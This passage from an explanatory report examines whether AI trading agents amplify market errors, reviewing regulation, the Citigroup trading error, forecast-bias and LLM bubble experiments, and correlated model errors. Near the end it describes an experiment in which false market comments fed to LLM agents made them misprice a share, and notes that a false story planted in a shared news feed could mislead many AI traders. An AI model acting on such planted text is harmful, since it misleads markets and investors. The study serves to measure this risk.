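In the United States, the SEC came closer to a new rule. In July 2023, under Gensler, it proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to remove or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The rule could have applied to an app that encourages customers to trade more because the broker earns money from each trade. Critics complained that its definition of that technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. This made little difference to the risk of a crash, because the rule would have protected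 customers from their own brokers but would not have addressed many funds relying on the same model.

### What single-firm checks miss

Controls on individual firms cannot detect when many firms are doing the same thing. For example, each of the nine traders who shorted the overpriced company sold 400,000 shares at a starting price of 110 dollars, an order worth 44 million dollars. If each trader's broker had a limit of 50 million, every order would pass, although together they were worth almost 400 million. No broker would see the total or know whether the traders shared a model.

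FMSB's review describes a similar danger in the corporate bond market. Two dealers independently use reinforcement-learning programs to set their quotes. If both programs respond to the same event by withdrawing their quotes, liquidity disappears, even though neither has broken a rule. FMSB considers this the same problem that ordinary automated trading poses, and argues that the risk of collusion between programs is in principle no different from that between two human traders. The claim about collusion is hard to reconcile with Dou and colleagues' simulations, where programs learned to cooperate without communicating, something people find difficult. FMSB accepts that fully autonomous traders could create new systemic risks, but thinks the risk is limited while people supervise the programs.

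Human supervision may not last. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to be involved in everything agents do, and notes that current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, argues that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm to the whole system. Testing is also harder for a program that keeps learning than for a fixed one, because it may behave differently a month after launch. Industry participants have told the Bank of England that traditional validation methods are under strain, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

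### Citigroup's trading error

Controls can also fail at the task they were designed for. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth 58 million dollars, but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. This created a basket worth 444 billion dollars. Citigroup's system displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through them all.

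The bank's controls blocked 255 billion dollars of the order. The remaining 189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. It sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares on European exchanges, about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, before the trader cancelled the order. Some European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup 27.8 million pounds, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it 33.9 million. The regulators found that Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and that its staff were slow to escalate alerts. The RTS 6 requirements had been in force for more than four years at the time of the trade.

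Sceptics can fairly point out that a person made the mistake, no AI was involved, and the market recovered quickly. The algorithm sold less than 1% of the order it received. But the case weakens the argument that existing rules are enough, because those rules let Citigroup choose its own limits and the bank chose badly. An AI trader that misread a price or unit would rely on the same kind of limits. If several firms' programs made the same mistake, each firm's controls would have to work.

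### Borrowed money and high prices

Finally, sceptics argue that AI can start a fall in prices, but borrowing turns it into a crisis. In the previous section's example, ten funds had borrowed four-fifths of the cost of their shares, and forced selling turned a fall of 1 dollar into one of 1.67 dollars. The price would have fallen by only 1 dollar if the funds had borrowed nothing, by about 1.11 dollars if they had borrowed half the cost (a 50% margin), and by 3.33 dollars if they had borrowed seven-eighths (a 12.5% margin).

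The Bank of England's July report provides evidence for this concern. It describes a significant rise in hedge fund borrowing in share markets and rapid growth in leveraged exchange-traded funds, which use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the market's daily return. For example, a fund that has 100 million dollars of investors' money and aims to double the market's return holds 200 million in shares. If the market falls by 5%, the fund loses 10 million, which leaves it with 190 million in shares but only 90 million of investors' money. It then has to sell 10 million in shares to get back to twice the investors' money. Because it sells after every fall and buys after every rise, the fund is a positive-feedback trader even without AI.

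Government bonds pose a similar problem, and America's stock-market circuit breakers do not cover them. The Bank found that hedge funds amplified movements in British government bond yields early in the 2026 Middle East conflict by reducing their borrowing. The market coped, partly because pension-related funds and money market funds had become more resilient since earlier crises.

High valuations could cause the initial shock. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that the share prices of AI companies depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) also reports a Bank of England estimate that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's amount. If profits disappoint, share prices could fall sharply even without AI trading agents.

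But those expectations are also forecasts, so AI traders may correct or encourage human errors here too. If the programs' forecasts are as optimistic as investors' are, their trades will help push prices higher before the fall.

Whether AI traders make the same mistake also matters more when investors borrow more. Borrowing can amplify a fall only once something has started it, and AI traders who disagreed about the news would be less likely to start one.

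## Do AI traders make the same forecasting errors as people?

Each of the four views depends on an assumption about how well AI traders forecast. In the example trade, analysts expect earnings of 5.50 dollars a share and the best estimate is 5.30. A program that also forecasts 5.50 will leave the mispricing in place. A program that forecasts 5.60 because forecasts have been rising will buy and make the mispricing worse.

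### Why an accurate forecaster can fail the bias test

A statistical forecaster learns from limited past data, and some of the patterns it finds are due to chance. Treating those chance patterns as lasting is called overfitting. Regularization, the damping described earlier, reduces overfitting but introduces a bias.

Suppose each dollar of good news about a company raises its earnings by 1 dollar. A forecaster with only a few years of data estimates this effect, and the estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.8. Its average squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. If the forecaster multiplies the estimate by 0.6, it becomes too low by 0.4 on average, which contributes 0.16 to the average squared error. But its standard deviation falls to 0.48, which contributes only 0.23. The biased estimate therefore has a lower average squared error than the unbiased one, 0.39 instead of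 0.64.

The bias shows up in the standard test. If the original estimate was exactly right, the damped forecast rises by 60 cents for each dollar of news, and earnings then exceed the forecast by 40 cents. Dividing the error by the revision gives a slope of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, which economists would normally read as underreaction.

Noise in the data has the opposite effect. When a misleading signal makes a company look stronger, the forecaster raises the forecast and earnings fail to follow. Frank and colleagues put both forces into one model. In a simple case, where the noise is new each period and the company's underlying earning power has a variance of 1, the slope is

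slope = [(1 − ρ²)λ − ρ²n] / [(1 − ρ²) + (1 + ρ²)n]

where ρ is the fraction of a change in earning power that survives to the next period, n is the variance of the noise and λ is the strength of the damping. If ρ is 0.5 and n is 1, a forecaster who uses no damping has a slope of −0.125 and seems to overreact. With λ at 1, the slope is +0.25 and the same forecaster seems to underreact. The forecaster passes the test only when λ is exactly one third.

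The forecaster in this model uses only the latest signal. A forecaster who knew how earnings behave and weighted every earlier signal properly would have a slope of zero. Failing the test is therefore still evidence of a shortcut, though the shortcut may be sensible.

Frank and colleagues also varied the damping in forecasts of American companies' actual earnings. They used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. The learning rate sets how much of each tree's correction is added, so a lower rate means more damping. At a rate of 0.01, the slope was 0.675 and the forecasts were poor. The most accurate forecasts came at a rate of 0.1, with a slope of 0.058 and an average squared error of 0.901. At 0.3 the slope was too close to zero to count as a bias, but the squared error rose to 0.923, so a firm that wants the most accurate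 forecasts would choose the 0.1 version, which still counts as biased.

### Machines do worse two years ahead

How machine-learning models compare with human analysts depends on how far ahead they forecast. Frank and colleagues used data from 1986 to 2019 to test gradient boosting, random forests and ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients towards zero.

| Forecaster | Slope, one year ahead | Squared error, one year ahead | Slope, two years ahead | Squared error, two years ahead |
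|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.114 | 0.959 | −0.003 | 1.988 |
| Ridge regression | 0.006 | 0.918 | −0.606 | 4.011 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.058 | 0.901 | −0.233 | 2.088 |
| Random forest | 0.044 | 0.892 | −0.237 | 2.076 |

For earnings one year ahead, the machine forecasts were more accurate than the analysts' and underreacted less. For earnings two years ahead, the analysts' errors had no detectable link to their forecast revisions, while the machine forecasts overreacted strongly. When the random forest raised its two-year forecast by 1 dollar, earnings fell short of the new forecast by about 24 cents on average. An AI agent that trades on such a forecast would introduce an error that the analysts did not make.

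Frank and colleagues attribute the overreaction to noise, which matters more at longer horizons. This explanation is reasonable for the two tree-based methods, which were only slightly less accurate than the analysts. It is less convincing for ridge regression, whose squared error was twice theirs. Its slope shrank from −0.606 to −0.190 when the researchers removed a large set of financial ratios from its inputs, which suggests overfitting.

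In other respects the machines made the same errors as people. Analysts' one-year earnings forecasts were too high by an average of 21 cents a share, compared with 10 cents for the random forest and 17 for ridge regression. Both analysts and machines also overestimated the earnings of companies that were investing heavily. When a company invested an extra 10% of its assets, the analysts' two-year forecasts overshot by about 19 cents more and the machines' by 21 to 23 cents more, possibly because the machines used the analysts' forecasts as an input. A trading program built on these forecasts would have been no better than the analysts at identifying an overvalued company during an investment boom.

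Human forecasts have changed too. From 2013 the analysts' one-year forecasts were slightly more accurate than the random forest's, with a squared error of 0.767 against 0.783. Frank and colleagues think analysts had started to use machine learning, since free software made it easy from about that time. As evidence, they compare 173 analysts who had technical training with 685 who did not. The technical group's slope fell by 0.167, from 0.020 to −0.147, and the other group's fell by 0.121, from 0.107 to −0.014. Chance could explain the difference between these falls, and nobody recorded which analysts used the software. If Frank and colleagues are right, human and machine errors will become more alike because people are adopting machine learning.

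### What this does to the machine yardstick

Some studies measure human bias by subtracting a machine forecast from the human one, as van Binsbergen and colleagues did with analysts. This works only if the machine forecast has no predictable error. In the worked trade, the analysts' forecast of 5.50 is 20 cents too high. If the machine forecast had half the analysts' error, it would be 5.40, and the measured bias would be only 10 cents. If the machine forecast were too low, at 5.20, the measured bias would be 30 cents.

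We cannot tell from the gap between a person's forecast and a machine's how much of the error belongs to each. This problem is worst for long horizons, where Frank and colleagues found the largest machine errors. Van Binsbergen and colleagues and Bianchi and colleagues also compared people's forecasts with actual outcomes, which avoids the problem and can establish that people made predictable errors.

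A trader might try to remove the machine's own bias by running the test on its past forecasts and adjusting the new ones. The average optimism is easy to subtract, but the slopes are harder to use because Frank and colleagues estimated them from the whole sample and adjusted for the average error of each company and each year. Nobody could have known those averages when the forecasts were made.

### LLM agents that ignore the crowd

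Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human errors. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, looked for one such error, herding. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

Eight participants trade an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. They act one per round, and each can buy one unit, sell one or pass. Each has a private clue, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier trades, and a computer sets the price, starting at 50. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

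In one version of the game, the price fully reflects what each trade reveals, so following their own clue is always the best choice for participants. The professionals did this in 46% of their decisions and the AI agents in 61%. In another version, the computer sets the price as if most trades were random, so the price moves too little. The list of past trades then contains information that the price doesn't reflect, and copying the majority can be profitable. The professionals followed their own clue 51% of the time and, by Hansen and Lee's estimate, herded about 6% of the time. The AI agents followed their own clue 97% of the time and never herded, although herding would have been the better choice in 37% of their decisions.

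In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases, one sale and one pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 if its clue was white and 30 if it was blue, which would have been correct before any trading. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83. An agent with a blue clue therefore sold the asset for 62 when it was worth 83 on average.

Hansen and Lee call it "rational" to follow one's own clue, but in this version it was often a mistake. The agents resisted the crowd because they neglected what the crowd knew. This error differs from herding and can help the market, because a trade that follows a private clue gives other traders new information. In Hansen and Lee's simulations of longer markets, prices approached the asset's true value faster with AI agents than with people, even when half of the simulated traders behaved like the human professionals.

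The agents did herd in 47% of decisions under different instructions. Hansen and Lee describe these as guidance towards maximising profit, but the prompt also stated explicitly when following the herd was optimal. In an earlier version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40% and Nova Pro in none. Telling an agent only that it was a professional trader trained to maximise profits made little difference. A bank that wants its agents to use other traders' information may therefore have to work out for itself when copying them is profitable.

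The models showed a more human weakness when red meant good news and green meant bad. In the second version, 51% of decisions then followed the clue, down from 99% with the usual meanings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time, even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, behaved much as it had with the usual meanings.

### LLM agents that know the value and still build a bubble

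Each participant in Hansen and Lee's game trades once, and the asset then pays what it is worth. Nobody can buy in order to resell, so bubbles in which people buy because they expect to find a later buyer cannot form. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) uses a market where such bubbles are possible.

Each market had 20 agents, all running the same model, and lasted 20 periods. Each agent started with four shares and 100 units of cash. Every period, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid an average dividend of 0.70. The experimenters bought back all the shares for 14 at the end, so a share was worth 0.70/0.05, or 14, throughout. The prompt explained this calculation and gave the answer.

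Some models used it well. The table shows the typical distance between the market price and 14 (the square root of the average squared gap) for eight of the fourteen models.

| Model running all 20 agents | Typical gap from the value of 14 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 |
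| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | less than 0.1 |

The average price across all the markets rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back, as in similar experiments with people. The agents' forecasts help explain the rise. If the price had risen 10% in the latest period, they expected the return over the next ten periods to be 4 to 6 percentage points higher. This is extrapolation, since the share's value had not changed. The agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Ouyang and Sui suggest that this is because a language model writes its forecast first and then has it in its context when it writes its order.

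Ouyang and Sui also report a disposition effect, the human habit of selling winners too early and holding on to losers. An agent was about 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller when the price was above what it had paid. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they set the purchase price of the agents' original shares at 14, the shares' fundamental value. For an agent that had bought nothing more, a "gain" therefore meant that the share was overpriced and selling was the right decision. The effect remained when they controlled for the agents' price forecasts, but extrapolation had distorted those forecasts.

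Some agents' written plans suggest that they knowingly bought overpriced shares. Ouyang and Sui used another language model to score the plans from 0 to 1 for each of twenty kinds of reasoning. The score for knowingly riding a bubble was about 0.2 higher when the price was above 14. Part of that rise is expected, because an agent has little reason to mention overpricing when there is none. A model's written reasons also may not be its real ones. But if the plans are accurate, these agents were buying in the hope of reselling at a higher price, much as hedge funds did with technology shares.

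The prompt had a large effect. Ouyang and Sui gave every agent added instructions that encouraged or discouraged one habit at a time. They describe the resulting numbers as reasoning scores, but the numbers appear to be average prices.

| Habit | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that a new era justifies high prices | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |
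| Riding a bubble in order to resell | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |

Without any added instruction, the average price was 16.96, almost 3 above the share's value. Encouraging agents to ride the bubble raised the overpricing to about 8, and discouraging them cut it to 1.4. Encouraging them to copy others barely changed the average price, which was 17.06. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions. The same results mean that a firm could make its agents more speculative, perhaps unintentionally, by adding a sentence to their prompt.

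### When a correct valuation makes a bad forecast

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested fifteen models, from small ones with 7 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their agents placed no orders. Six of them forecast the next period's price for 50 periods, and their forecasts set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

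The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The asset is worth 3/0.05, or 60. The agents knew the average dividend and the interest rate, so they could calculate this value, but they did not know the price formula or see one another's forecasts. They earned up to 1,300 points a period for accuracy, and nothing if their forecast missed the price by more than 7.

Under these rules, an agent can earn less by forecasting the asset's correct value than by matching the other agents' forecasts. Suppose five agents forecast 80 and the sixth forecasts the correct value, 60. The average forecast is 76.67, so the price is 75.87. The sixth agent misses by almost 16 and earns nothing, while each of the others misses by about 4 and earns 848 points. If the sixth agent also forecasts 80, the price is 79.05 and all six earn 1,276 points each.

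A bubble can grow in this market without any forecast errors. If the price is 80 and everyone expects 81, the formula gives (81 + 3)/1.05, which is 80. If everyone then expects 82.05, the next price is 81, as forecast. The gap between the price and the asset's value of 60 grows by 5% each period, from 20 to 21 to 22.05, yet a researcher testing these forecasts would find no bias.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods. When all six agents ran the same model, the results varied widely between models. The most advanced models settled on 60, the asset's value. Some of the weaker models also formed no bubbles, but they did not forecast rationally. Other models produced bubbles like those in the original human experiment.

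When Saxena and colleagues placed the advanced models among agents that followed trends, the models began to follow trends too. Some earned more than the simpler agents by doing so, and Gemini 3 Flash appeared to reason about what the others would forecast. Its higher earnings came with larger price swings. Bubbles sometimes formed even though only a minority of the agents ran models that produced bubbles on their own.

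### Why the experiments disagree

Earlier experiments were more reassuring. Hansen and Lee describe a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues in which LLM agents priced an asset close to its fundamental value. They also describe a study by Muntoni in which prices were less volatile than with human traders, though this depended on the prompt and the model's randomness setting. In a third study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not strictly rational but varied less than people do. Saxena and colleagues also describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which newer reasoning models behaved like fundamentalists, who expect prices to return to fundamental value.

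The three main studies differ in ways that affect what an agent gains from a rising price.

| | Hansen and Lee | Ouyang and Sui | Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' task | Trade once, using a private clue | Trade repeatedly and forecast prices | Forecast prices |
| Fundamental value | Unknown until the end | Stated in the prompt | Agents can calculate it |
| What agents see of others | Every trade | Past prices and trading volumes | Past prices |
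| Reward for joining a rise | None | A profit on resale | A more accurate forecast |
| Outcome | Very little copying | Bubbles with some models | Bubbles with some models and mixtures |

Whether agents could profit from joining a price rise probably explains their behaviour better than the other differences between the studies do. Only agents that could gain from a bubble followed the crowd, and not all of them did. Bubbles formed among Ouyang and Sui's agents even though all of them were told the fundamental value. Hansen and Lee's agents saw every trade but mostly ignored those trades, so seeing other traders' actions was not enough by itself to cause herding.

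The model matters too, but newer models are not always steadier. Llama 3.1 70B produced the worst mispricing in Ouyang and Sui's study, while the later Llama 3.3 70B kept the price within about 0.2 of its value. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More reasoning may help. In experiments by Cartea and colleagues (2026), cited by Ouyang and Sui, it reduced speculation but did not end it.

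All three studies used models released before the middle of 2026. In Shimao's small test, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol gave private information slightly less weight than GPT-5.2 did. If that pattern holds more widely, the excessive reliance on private information that Hansen and Lee found may be fading. Shimao's test provides no evidence about bubbles, because the models did not trade with anyone.

None of the three studies put people and AI agents in the same live market. Hansen and Lee mixed them only in simulations, where both behaved as they had in separate experiments. Saxena and colleagues' results suggest that behaviour in separate experiments is a poor guide to behaviour in a mixed market, because their most advanced agents changed strategy when the other participants changed.

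### What a shared error does to prices

Competition can remove only the part of an error that the competitors recognise. Suppose AI traders share half of the analysts' optimism in the worked trade and expect earnings of 5.40. This is roughly the ratio between the random forest's average error and the analysts'. At 20 times earnings, they value the share at 108 dollars instead of 106. Their short sales push the price down from 110 towards 108, where they stop, because they think the price is right. With N traders, the remaining mispricing is

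gap = 2 + 2 / (N + 1)

Nine traders leave a gap of 2.20 dollars, compared with 40 cents if they shared none of the optimism. Adding a thousand more traders would still leave a gap of 2 dollars, and cheap computing would help only if it improved the forecasts. If the traders were too pessimistic and valued the share at 104, their competition would create a new mispricing of almost 2 dollars in the other direction.

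This evidence supports a narrower version of the optimistic view. Statistical forecasters should be able to correct errors in one-year earnings forecasts, where they beat analysts over most of the period Frank and colleagues studied. They are less likely to correct errors in two-year forecasts or excessive optimism about companies that invest heavily. LLM agents may correct some errors and repeat others, depending on the model and its instructions.

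AI traders that forecast better than people may still make human errors worse. A better model may correct an agent that amplifies a bubble by mistakenly extrapolating past prices. But an agent that values a share correctly can still amplify the bubble deliberately, by buying the share above that value to resell it. Saxena and colleagues' advanced models valued the asset correctly when grouped with similar models but followed the trend when grouped with trend followers, so their skill made them more likely to add to a bubble. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement-learning traders also drove prices away from fundamental value, although they had not inherited any errors from human text.

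### A test that could settle the question

Part of the answer could come from real earnings forecasts. Researchers would record an AI trader's forecast for each company before the results came out, and then estimate

AI error = β₀ + β₁ × analysts' revision + noise

This is the standard test with the machine's error in place of the analysts'. If the analysts' slope is −0.4 and the machine's is close to that, the machine shares their overreaction. If the machine's slope is close to zero, the machine has avoided the error and could trade against it. The test should cover only earnings announced after the model's training data ended, because a language model may have memorized earlier results. Researchers would also need the trader's orders, to check whether it sells when its forecast is lower than the analysts' or buys to profit from a further rise.

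Measuring how AI traders affect prices would require an experiment in which people and current AI models trade with each other for real money. The researchers would randomly vary one factor at a time (the number of AI traders, their instructions or the opportunity to resell) and compare the mispricing with that in an all-human market under the same rules. The game should be unfamiliar. Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that language models have been trained on finance textbooks and accounts of the classic bubble experiments, so an agent playing a well-known game may just reproduce its published result. The researchers would also have to run each market many times, because under identical conditions Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets sometimes settled at the asset's value and sometimes produced repeated bubbles.

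## How alike are AI traders' decisions, and when does likeness do harm?

Meng and Chen had to infer the similarity of AI traders' signals from investment managers' returns. Researchers can measure it more directly by giving many models the same information and comparing their decisions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, then put some of the models into simulated markets.

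### Two parts of a trade

Ross and colleagues split each trade into a part that responds to the mispricing and a remainder:

trade = λ × (fundamental value − price) + remainder

Here λ is the number of shares an agent buys for each dollar of underpricing. Suppose λ is 1.2 and a share worth 120 dollars trades at 100. The corrective part of the trade is then 24 shares, and if the agent buys 30, the remainder is 6. A recent price trend, a news story or spare cash might explain it. The remainder is not always a mistake, but it does not depend on the size of the mispricing.

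Like the errors in Meng and Chen's equation, unrelated remainders mostly cancel across many agents, but correlated ones do not. For N agents, the average remainder has a variance of

variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' remainders. (In Meng and Chen's equation, ρ is the weight on a shared error, so the equivalent correlation is its square.) The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second does not contain N, so it sets a floor.

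Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies that ρ is about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance if remainders are independent | Variance if ρ is 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0112 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |

With 100 agents, the variance of the average remainder is almost 50 times what it would be if the agents were independent, so its typical size is about seven times as large. Going from 10 agents to 100 barely reduces the variance. The result for 100 agents comes from the formula, which Ross and colleagues checked only on groups of two to eight models. They regard larger populations as an open test.

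### More capable models trade more alike

To estimate the correlations, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 scenarios, which differed in mispricing, price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part of each average that responded to the mispricing, and compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading, had more similar remainders. Depending on the test, a regression on the pair's average score and on whether both models came from the same company explained 48% or 58% of the variation in the correlations. Coming from the same company made no detectable difference. If this holds for real traders, firms that buy the best model from different suppliers will gain less variety than they expect.

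The evidence for this is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest. Each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can shift six correlations at once. The paper lists eight models rather than seven, including the tiny Llama 3.2 3B. A weak model that overlooks the trend or the analysts' views will have a low correlation with every other model because it misses information that the others use. Some of the likeness among strong models may therefore be shared competence. GPT-5.4 nano has the second-lowest score on the first capability test but the third-highest on the second. The most capable model on the list, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is older than the best models of late 2026.

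A higher correlation doesn't necessarily raise the floor, because the floor is ρ multiplied by σ². If a better model raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 but cuts σ² from 0.030 to 0.012, the floor falls from 0.0090 to 0.0072. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both numbers. They show that the correlation rises with capability, but they report a single floor for the whole panel rather than separate floors for weak and strong models.

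Research outside finance supports the link between capability and likeness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and suppliers differed. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

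Agreement on a "wrong" answer can also mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models had failed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in some such cases the test was flawed. Researchers who grade AI traders against later share prices face a similar problem. A sound forecast can fail when a surprise hits the company, and every model that made it then appears to share an error.

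### What a crowd of models is worth

The variance formula also gives the number of independent forecasters who would do as well as a correlated crowd:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to agents that bet on quiz answers in a simulated market. All ten agents ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and the correlation between their errors was 0.70. The ten agents were therefore equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more agents cannot raise the effective number above 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Consistent with the formula, markets of 5 to 40 agents chose the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single agent.

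Part of the likeness came from training. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the error correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. Competing firms choosing between the two versions would all take the more accurate one, which also had the higher error correlation.

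Using different models helps only a little. Across four model families, the error correlation was 0.40, so ten agents would provide about as much information as 2.2 independent forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine leading models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes when judging how pairs of sentences relate. Suppliers' names may not reveal which models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection.

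Unlike those tests, *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) involved shares. It recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks between February and November 2026. All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times, and in about 96% of those cases they all recommended buying. The correlation between their errors over the following month was 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent forecasters. The majority call was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for three equally accurate independent models.

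| Crowd | Correlation | Worth in independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues: ten agents on one small model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues: ten agents from different families (calculated) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Ross and colleagues: 100 trading agents (calculated from the remainders) | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Zhang: three models that all made a call | 0.96 | 1.03 |

Zhang's correlation is so high partly because of how the test works. Three forecasters who always say "buy" are right and wrong on the same days, even if they reason differently. The sample also leaves out days when any of the models made no call. Across all their calls, DeepSeek recommended selling 27.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for Gemini and 1.8% for Claude.

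But the optimism matters, because AI traders cannot correct an error they share with human analysts. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) found this optimism in a larger test on 500 American stocks, where existing models predicted gains in 69% to 76% of cases but only 51% of the stocks rose. Extra training on the forecasting task reduced the optimism, so it does not seem to be permanent.

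People who make their own trading decisions may also start making more similar choices. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many forecasters can privately consult the same AI model, which then influences all of them. Zhang cites a study that found more one-sided trading in the shares of hard-to-analyse companies after the launch of ChatGPT. This fits the idea that investors had begun to rely on the same models, but the timing cannot prove it.

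### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one stock over 100 rounds to find out how likeness among traders affects prices. The stock's fundamental value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The LLM agents saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of fundamental value. The other traders bought and sold at random. Each market used a single language model, and the researchers varied the proportion of traders that ran it from none to all.

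Prices became more accurate as the proportion of LLM agents rose. When the stock was underpriced, every agent's corrective trade was a purchase, so the agents' likeness helped to close the gap. In markets with no random traders, the average gap between price and fundamental value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini also traded most aggressively on the gap, with a λ of 1.51, compared with only 1.15 for Sonnet. The three models rank in the reverse order on general tests, so aggressive trading mattered more than capability in this market.

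The result supports the optimistic view of AI trading less than it seems to. The agents received an estimate of the share's value and only had to act on it. Real traders have to produce that estimate themselves, and shared forecast errors arise at that step. Random traders are also a weak comparison, because human investors usually know something about what they are buying.

For the last experiment, Ross and colleagues added eight market comments to every agent's instructions in every round. When the comments were vague and pointed in different directions, every order pushed the price the right way. In the harmful version, all eight comments falsely claimed that the estimate of fundamental value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

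Suppose a share's price is 100 and the estimate of its value, 120, is correct. An agent that believes the estimate is 25% too high will value the share at 96 and sell when it should buy. If all the agents do this, the price moves towards 96 instead of 120. In markets made up only of LLM agents, pricing errors reached five to seven times their level among random traders. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction.

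This experiment mostly tests whether agents follow instructions. The comments told the agents which way to adjust the estimate, no agent had a separate source of information, and the false story never ended. A group of people in the same position might also have sold. Each condition had only three runs. No trader used borrowed money, so the harm was mispricing and volatility rather than a financial crisis.

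The experiment also can't separate the effect of using similar models from the effect of reading a common source. Each market ran only one model, but a mixture of equally trusting models would probably have made the same mistake. Ross and colleagues' theory implies this, because it treats errors caused by shared information as common to every model family. Someone could therefore mislead many AI traders at once by planting a false story in a news feed they all read, without knowing which models they used.

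### A run on a fund

In Ross and colleagues' market, an agent only has to compare a price with an estimate of value. During a crisis, a trader also has to guess what other traders will do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, studied this problem with a simulated mutual fund that has 50 investors, of whom 30 must decide whether to withdraw or stay. An investor who withdraws receives 1 immediately. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell 1.25 of its assets, and the investors who stay bear the loss. Each of them receives

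payoff = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number who withdraw and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments.

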